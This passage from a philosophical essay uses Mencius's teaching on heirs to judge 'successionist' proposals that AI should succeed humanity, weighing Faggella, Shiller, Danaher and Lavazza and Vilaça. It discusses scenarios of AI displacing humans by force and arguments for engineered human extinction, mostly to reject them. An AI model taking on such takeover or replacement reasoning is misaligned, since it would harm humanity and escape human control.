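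The terms on which Shun took the throne are much harder for Faggella to meet. Shun was accepted by the people he was going to rule. They had lived under his administration for twenty-eight years, and when he withdrew, they could have taken their lawsuits to Yao's son. An AI that already ran the courts, the power stations and the armies could not give people a real choice by withdrawing. And if humanity died out during the succession, the AI would have no people to rule and would have acquired humanity's territory as an invader does.

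Mencius and Faggella also measure worth differently. Mencius says Shun and Yu succeeded because they had benefited the people for many years. Faggella's definition begins with capability, intelligence and the ability to survive, which a ruler can have without benefiting anybody else. Confucians remembered the last Shang king as a monster, yet Sima Qian describes him as quick-witted and strong enough to fight wild animals with his bare hands, and says he used his cleverness to reject advice.

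A successionist might answer that humanity is the tyrant, given how it treats other animals. If so, that would be a reason to take power away from humans, but not necessarily to end their line. The Zhou let the Shang line continue in Song even after overthrowing its last king.

*Why I am not a successionist* makes a similar distinction with an imagined case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, sterilise the chimps peacefully, and take over the planet. The author thinks this is different in kind from one species evolving into another, and would prefer a future that belongs to our actual descendants even if it contained less total good. On the Mencian view, llamas this good might have had a claim to govern the chimps, but they would have lost it by sterilising them, even peacefully, because that left the chimps without heirs.

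The same essay grants that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. Faggella's argument is strongest here, since he thinks we will probably fade out anyway. A successor that arrives when the old family is already dying has not wronged it, and a good successor is better than a bad one. But Faggella's forecast assumes that we get AGI, and some of the people who will decide whether we do were in his audience, so they cannot excuse themselves by saying the line was ending anyway.

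Joe Carlsmith, a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was another guest on Faggella's podcast. Speaking for himself in the episode *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, he described the worthy successor as a civilisation that has grown wiser, not as a single entity. AI would help people think more clearly and would not replace them. Mencius would have had little reason to oppose this role for AI, which resembles Shun's twenty-eight years as Yao's minister more than his reign.

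### If keeping humans costs too much

Faggella has not discussed Mencius, but his image of the torch suggests how he would reply. If AI minds could live far richer lives than ours, the land and energy that keep humans alive could support more of those minds instead. Every human family would then take the place of something better. Protecting human families anyway might look like prejudice in favour of one's own kind. In 2015, according to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of such prejudice, calling it "speciesism" not to want digital minds to take over.

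One answer is that little would be lost. Shun could govern the kingdom well while Yao's son held a piece of it. Faggella hopes for an intelligence that could populate galaxies, and such an intelligence could do without one planet. This is a good practical argument, but it does not settle the question of principle. Someone who wants as much value as possible will still count the planet as a loss, since a great many minds might run on the energy of one star. A Confucian who relied only on the loss being small would also have to concede if it became larger.

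Mencius gives a firmer answer in 2A2. Asked what Confucius had in common with two other sages, he says that none of them would have done a single unjust thing, or killed a single innocent person, to gain the whole world. One of the two was Yi Yin, who, Mencius says in 5A7, would not have given or taken a straw against what was right, even for the kingdom. By Mencius's standard, a successor willing to end the human line for the sake of greater value would be unworthy to rule, whatever its other merits.

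Mencius 7A35 bears on whether humans should step aside voluntarily, which is a separate question from what a successor may not do. A disciple asks what Shun would have done as king if his father had murdered someone. Mencius says that Shun would not have stopped the judge from arresting his father. He would have thrown away the kingdom like a worn-out sandal, secretly carried his father to the seashore, and lived there happily without thinking of the kingdom again. The kingdom would have lost the best ruler it could hope for, but Mencius does not weigh that loss against the father. A person asked to let the human line end for the good of the galaxies could similarly reply that the ancestors come first.

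The passage is uncomfortable to rely on because the murderer escapes and the victim's family gets nothing. This kind of loyalty can wrong strangers, and a Confucian who invokes it against Faggella should admit that the strangers might include an enormous number of happy minds. If he is right about what AI could experience, keeping the human line going might mean giving up that happiness, and Mencius will not persuade people who care only about total happiness.

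But they also have to know that the successor's idea of value is better than ours, and they can't infer that from its intelligence. The people who went to Shun could not see into his mind either, but they had seen him mourn Yao for three years and then keep away from Yao's son.

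## How to judge a handover from humans to AI

Passage 4A26 of the *Mencius* is about sons and their parents. The book contains no duty to keep the human species going, and Mencius can hardly have imagined that the species might end. Anyone who wants to judge a handover from humans to AI by this passage first has to show that the duty to have an heir extends beyond the family.

### From the family to humanity

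The simplest argument for extending the duty is that humanity consists of families. If every family ends, all the dead lose their heirs. Every family would then have the failing described in 4A26, and none could remedy it by adopting a brother's son. A Confucian could regard this as a disaster without treating humanity as a single ancestor.

This argument implies that if only one family survived, the outcome would be nearly as bad as extinction, because every other ancestral line would have ended. Most people would think it far better. The odd result comes largely from tracing descent only through sons, since the lines merge once daughters count. Thirty generations back, a person's family tree has about a billion places, more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many of them. The trees of any two strangers overlap if traced back far enough, and a few thousand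 survivors would descend from a great many of the dead. A Confucian who accepts daughters as heirs therefore has some reason to regard humanity as one very large kin group.

The argument against extending the duty to humanity as a whole is that a son owes it to particular ancestors because of what they gave him. Confucius called it flattery to sacrifice to other people's spirits, and Mencius attacked a follower of Mozi who wanted to care for everyone's parents alike. A family has its own altar and anniversaries, but humanity has no common rites, no shared order of mourning, and no agreement about what the dead want, if they want anything.

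Some philosophers have tried to build a wider duty from Confucian ideas. *Confucianism and Intergenerational Ethics* (Hourdequin and Wong, 2021) describes people as embedded in relationships that stretch across space and time. Hu's *Moral Motivation for Future Generations, Naturally* explains how this can produce duties to people not yet born. We owe our characters partly to people now dead, and since we often can't return the benefit to them, we owe it to those we may influence in turn.

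Hu finds a gap in this account because communities die out. When one does, nobody remains to receive its influence, and its last members have no reason of this kind to care about whoever comes later. Future people might also ignore what we leave them. Hu's example of such ingratitude is Han Fei, who said that people once made one man king for teaching them to build nests in trees and another for teaching them to make fire with a drill, but that people in a later age would laugh at anyone who did the same.

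Hu tries to fill the gap with Mencius's view that compassion is natural. Mencius says that anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm, whoever the child's parents are. He also tried to get a king who had pitied an ox to feel the same for his subjects, whom the king never saw. Hu compares those subjects to future people, who are also remote and can't bargain with us. *Confucianism and Transgenerational Grounds for Justice* (2023) also extends the virtues Mencius taught to later generations, including on climate change.

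These are good reasons to treat future people well, but they don't show that there have to be any. The child at the well already exists, but if a generation has no successors, there is nobody for it to pity, so compassion gives it no reason to continue the line. Mencius's saying about heirs can still explain why ending the line is wrong, because the people wronged are in the past.

The duty therefore extends to humanity only in a limited form. The living together owe it to the dead that some of the dead's kin remain, though no individual owes the species a child. This is an inference from 4A26, and a Confucian who thinks duties belong only to families could reject it. Even that Confucian would have to admit that extinction breaks the duty in every family.

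### When there is nobody left to adopt

The usual Chinese remedy for a missing heir is adoption, which moves an existing person from one family to another. When Chengdie adopted Dekeng from his brother Sendie, Sendie had one son fewer. If a village has ten houses and nine boys, adoption can decide which house has no heir, or one boy can perform the ancestral rites for two houses, as the Qing allowed for certain brothers. If the whole lineage has no boys, there is no one to adopt.

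A small generation can continue the family lines of a much larger one. If daughters count as heirs and every couple has one child, that child is heir to four grandparents and eight great-grandparents. No line ends, even though the population halves in each generation. So Mencius's saying is an objection to a generation having no children at all, but not to a smaller population.

At that point only an outsider could be the heir. Chinese law would have declared the household extinct. A Japanese house would have looked for a stranger to adopt, but his own parents would have had to give him up. Adopting an AI would be the only remedy left, and it would be better than the traditional ones in one respect, because it would not take a child from another family.

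### What successors are for

A debt to the dead is an unusual reason for wanting successors. Philosophers who write about AI successors mostly appeal to the welfare of those who will live later or the needs of the living.

Derek Shiller makes the argument from welfare in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including the capacity for love and joy, and that leaving out our cruelty, biases and ageing bodies will be fairly easy. He proposes that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations where we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. Because land, energy and raw materials are limited, and artificial creatures could live much better lives on them than we do, he concludes that we should engineer our own extinction and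 leave the planet to them.

Shiller supports the principle with a more familiar one, that we should not ruin the climate for our own profit. Most people accept this, although a different climate policy would lead to different people being born, so the victims of the bad policy would not exist without it. Shiller argues that if our choices determine who exists, we can hardly ever make a particular future person worse off. A rule against harming the future must then be a rule against choosing the worse of two futures, and he sees no good reason to accept that rule without also accepting that we have a reason to choose the better one.

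A Mencian can accept Shiller's principle and reject his conclusion, because the principle applies only when little sacrifice is required. Shiller counts what the living would lose and leaves out the dead. He could reply that the dead feel nothing, so disappointing them does no harm. But most people think they should carry out a dead parent's will even though the parent would feel no difference and even if nobody would ever find out. Appealing to what we owe the dead also avoids the puzzle about identity, because we owe it to particular people who have already lived, while who will exist in the future is still unsettled.

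This doesn't prove that the debt outweighs everything else. If artificial lives could be as good as Shiller hopes, a reasonable person might decide not to honour our debt to the dead. That would still be a serious failure, but Shiller presents it as little more than overcoming an attachment. He compares favouring our own species to favouring our own race or sex. Honouring a debt to particular people isn't prejudice, though, just as a woman who repays a loan from her mother isn't prejudiced against other people's mothers.

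In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher retells a 2013 thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, which starts from the perspective of people alive now. In it, you know that you will live a long, normal life, but that thirty days after your death a catastrophe will destroy all human life. The catastrophe won't affect you directly, yet Scheffler thinks that many of your projects would lose their value for you. For example, there is less point in looking for a cure for cancer if nobody will need one.

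Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, groups our reasons for caring about future people into reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. All four reasons grow out of things we are already attached to and want to preserve. Greaves explains in a review of the book that Scheffler is rejecting the broadly utilitarian view that we care about future people out of moral duty, moved mainly by sympathy.

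Danaher thinks AI could give the living what they need from the future. He argues that our successors only have to be human-like, with interests and values similar to ours, and that artificial ones might be a safer choice because disease would not threaten them. He stresses that this matters because of its effect on us, not on them. Crocker (2021), in a blog post on Scheffler, also doubts that our concern for the future depends on the familiar causal links between generations.

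The cancer researcher is a problem for Danaher because her cure would be as useless to successors who never get ill as it would be if nobody were left. Artificial offspring might continue a composer's work, but they would make much of medicine, farming and child-rearing pointless, and these occupations give many lives meaning. Scheffler's reasons of love are also hard to satisfy with a substitute, since people who love humanity may not want something similar in its place.

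Mencius cares most about a successor's relationship with the dead. Danaher says it might be an advantage, but perhaps not a requirement, for artificial offspring to be willing to relate to their makers somewhat as children do. A world of contented machines that shared our tastes and never thought about us could satisfy him, but no one there would make the offerings to the dead that concerned Zhao Qi. A man who hated humanity and looked forward to an asteroid destroying it would have few of Scheffler's reasons to want successors, but Mencius's reason would still apply to him because he had parents.

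### Five kinds of handover

The table shows, for each kind of handover, whether humanity would have an heir by the standards of birth, Chinese adoption, the Japanese household and teaching. The verdicts are inferences from the older rules. No Confucian source covers these cases, and Confucians could disagree about some of the verdicts.

| Case | Birth | Chinese adoption | Japanese household | Teaching | Reasoning |
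|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI works alongside human families | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | People go on having children, so humans remain the heirs and AI can help without taking their place. |
| People dwindle to nothing by choice while AI takes over | No | No | Perhaps | Partly | The last people could train and appoint an AI, but they would have ended a line that they were able to continue. |
| AI displaces people by force | No | No | No | No | An AI that destroys the existing heirs cannot claim to continue their line, however much it learned from them. |
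| AI remains after an unrelated catastrophe | No | No | Perhaps | Yes, if it practises what it learned | The AI has wronged nobody and could tend the dead, but it is not their kin. |
| AI later raises new humans | Yes, from human embryos | Yes, from human embryos | Yes | Yes, if it teaches them well | The children would be the heirs, and the AI would be the guardian who brought them up. |

**AI alongside families.** Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, expects Confucians to welcome self-driving cars because passengers can talk to their families, and robot carers if these give old and disabled people more time with those they love. He worries that people might imagine a bond with the robots, and suggests that designers could make the robots ugly to prevent this.

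Lau 劉 (2025), a Hong Kong bioethicist, asks in a newspaper column whether people will still need to start families and have children if AI can run society and satisfy their emotional needs. Lau is generally optimistic about AI, but thinks relying on it for everything could lead to humanity's decline or extinction. An AI that supported families in every practical way could still leave them without descendants if people came to prefer its company to each other's. So whether AI is a good helper depends partly on whether people who live with it keep having children.

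Shiller recommends a handover in which humanity dwindles by choice. He wouldn't impose it on people who object, ask anyone to die early, or stop anyone from having children. He imagines each generation being much smaller than the last, with the final humans enjoying the company of their artificial progeny.

If humanity were left without a human heir, it would be hard to say who was at fault. A childless couple in a world of billions has not ended humanity, just as a younger brother's childlessness did not end a kin group when the senior line went on. Only the last few couples would face the choice between a human heir and none, and it would be unfair to put the whole duty on them because everyone before them had left it to somebody else. The burden would fall hardest on women, whom families have already punished in Mencius's name for not having sons. A Confucian can say that humanity would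 have no proper heir without claiming that anybody may force a woman to provide one. Mencius praised Shun for marrying when others would have stopped him, which does not justify making people marry.

For a handover to be "by choice", people must also have a real alternative. If AI systems owned the land and the power stations, and people gave up having children because they couldn't afford to house them, the choice would hardly be theirs, even if nobody had used violence.

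Shiller concedes that if humans are worth keeping for the sake of diversity, a token number in small communities would do. This concession would change the verdict. A few people can be heirs to a great many ancestors, so these communities might be enough to keep humanity's line going. But they would have to be free to grow, remember their dead and run their own affairs. Otherwise they would have less independence than the lords of Song, whom the Zhou left in charge of their own state.

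**Displacement by force.** Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) want to prevent human extinction, but in *Human Extinction and AI* they consider what would follow if a superintelligent AI caused it. In the AI's defence, they suggest that it could be called a "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it, and it would incorporate much of what they had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother Abel and went on to have both good and bad descendants.

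The comparison helps their opponents. Cain had descendants, but they weren't Abel's, and nobody in Genesis treats Cain as continuing his brother's line. When Eve later bears Seth, she says that God has given her another child in place of Abel. Cain could not take Abel's place because he had murdered him. An AI that killed the people who made it would also be more like a child who kills a parent than a brother who kills a brother, and it would have failed as a student too, as the archer Pang Meng did when he killed his teacher.

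Lavazza and Vilaça are right that the descendants of a killer can be good. Later AI systems might regret what their predecessors had done and tend human graves with devotion. They would deserve credit for this, but their predecessors would have left no human alive to accept them as heirs.

**AI after a catastrophe.** Most of Lavazza and Vilaça's article concerns a slower disaster, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, that gives people time to prepare. They argue that humans have great value, and that if we can't survive, we should try to save part of this value by building artificial "heirs". Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a humanoid robot to learn to imitate her gravely ill daughter so that it can take the girl's place if she dies. Robots could copy particular people or combine traits typical of humans.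 They would probably not be conscious, so they would preserve only some of what mattered.

A copy of a person is not quite an heir, because an heir belongs to the next generation and takes over from someone who has gone. The mother in the novel wants her daughter back. If the copies lasted indefinitely, a society of them would have no next generation. Lavazza and Vilaça notice a version of this problem and suggest that the robots could have limited lifespans, so they would have to build others to follow them.

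Since nobody could build billions of such robots, they also ask whom to copy, including whether writers should come first for their ability to express a wide range of feelings and whether criminals should be left out. They doubt that the peoples of the world could agree in time, so they would leave the decision to a machine-learning algorithm, though they think people could vote to rely on it. Such a vote would give the AI a better claim to be humanity's appointed heir than any announcement a company made on its own. But choosing the most suitable people to copy serves the new society's needs, and an heir to humanity would also owe something to people no algorithm would have selected.

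An AI in this position wouldn't have to believe that the dead eat the offerings. *Ghosts and Intergenerational Justice* (2024) argues that early Confucians treated the spirit world in an "as if" mode, owing the spirits respect while keeping a distance from them. A machine could perform the rites in much the same way, although the doubts about its reverence would remain. AI has a better claim to be humanity's heir here than in any other situation in which humanity has ended, because it took nothing from anyone and nobody else is available.

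**AI that raises new humans.** Lavazza and Vilaça hope that artificial successors might eventually restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms into beings like us. Even if these people were exactly like us, they would not descend from us, so they would fail the test of birth that children from frozen human embryos would pass. The Chinese rules would treat them at best as foundlings. A Japanese household would care less about where they came from, provided they took it over and cared for its dead.

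In Sima Qian's account of the destruction of the Zhao family in Jin, a family friend named Cheng Ying hides the only surviving child in the mountains and raises him for fifteen years, until the boy can recover his family's position. Cheng Ying saves the Zhao line but never becomes its heir. An AI that raised human children could play the same role, as long as it gave up control when they were old enough to govern themselves.

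The AI would also have to be the children's teacher. Bell thinks Confucians would object to AI teachers unless human ones were unavailable, and would even then regard them as "necessary second choices". With no humans left to teach them, the children would learn everything about their ancestors from a machine. They might decide, like Han Fei, that the old ways had nothing to offer them, and they would have the right to do so, as human children always have.

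Wanting heirs too much can lead one to neglect the heirs themselves. If the planet were still poisoned, an AI that brought children into it so that the dead would have offerings would be using the children to serve the dead. Mencius would not have admired this, given what he said about a king who let his people starve. The AI should wait until it could give the children a decent life, even if no one made offerings for a thousand years. The founders of the Zhou revived lines that had lapsed, so a gap need not end humanity's line for good.

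### Shun's exception

People who build AI successors might appeal to Shun, who married without telling his parents because they would have refused permission. Much of humanity would also refuse if AI companies asked to build its successors. Lau reports that in October 2025 more than 850 public figures and experts signed a call to stop developing superintelligence. Perhaps the builders should go ahead anyway, to continue humanity's line.

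The story offers them some support. Shun's parents were wrong, he knew what they would say, and he did not wait for them to change their minds. He also had the backing of Yao, who gave him his daughters in marriage. Mencius explains in 5A2 that Yao did not tell Shun's parents either, for the same reason. A company with its government's approval could claim to be in a similar position.

Mencius excused Shun for marrying without telling his parents because the marriage was meant to give them heirs. Their grandchildren would carry on the line and make offerings to them, so his parents would benefit too. If AI successors replaced humanity, people whose consent the builders had not sought would lose the heirs they already had. The concern for heirs that excused Shun is therefore a reason to stop the builders.

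Shun also had no other way to get an heir, whereas billions of people can still have children. The builders' best reply is that AIs are humanity's children too, so building them adds to the family rather than ending it. Even if one accepts this, they would be risking heirs whom everybody recognises for one whose status is in doubt. Shun's marriage endangered nobody else's children. If building an AI carried no such risk, the builders would not need his example, since humanity would have its heirs anyway.

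Shun's exception fits an approaching natural catastrophe much better. Suppose a virus had made everyone infertile and no cure was in sight. A small group might be justified in preparing an AI to preserve embryos or tend the dead, even if there was no time to get everyone's agreement or a hostile government had forbidden it. They would not be depriving anyone of heirs. Like the man who pulls his sister-in-law out of the water, they could break the ordinary rule only as far as the emergency required, and they would have to stop if a cure were found.

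### Readers who owe Mencius nothing

The table's verdicts depend on premises about heirs that many people reject, so it can't prove to them that a handover would be wrong. Someone who isn't a Confucian may reasonably object that the dead can't go hungry if they don't exist, and that a rule from an ancient Chinese book has no authority over a programmer in California.

Parts of the case hold up fairly well outside Confucianism, though. Hu says the ideas in the Mencian account are not exclusive to it. Many people who don't believe in ghosts feel they owe something to those who came before them, and Scheffler bases concern for the human future on attachments anyone might have. *Moral responsibilities to future generations*, a dissertation from Utrecht University, finds adequate grounds for duties between generations in both Confucianism and the theory of human rights. This agreement is limited,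 since a duty to protect the rights of future people doesn't by itself require that future people exist.

Han Fei's objection also loses much of its force because it covers only customs. He was right that nobody has to live in a tree out of gratitude to the man who invented nests. But we can drop our ancestors' customs and still think it would be wrong to let everything they worked for end with us.

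The strongest reply works even if outsiders don't accept the debt. A handover would affect everybody, including the great many people who believe they owe their parents and ancestors descendants. Shiller wouldn't replace humanity against the wishes of the living, so their wishes count even on his view. And a person can wrong a debtor without owing the creditor anything. If I steal the money my neighbour has set aside to repay his father, I wrong my neighbour even though I never borrowed from his father.
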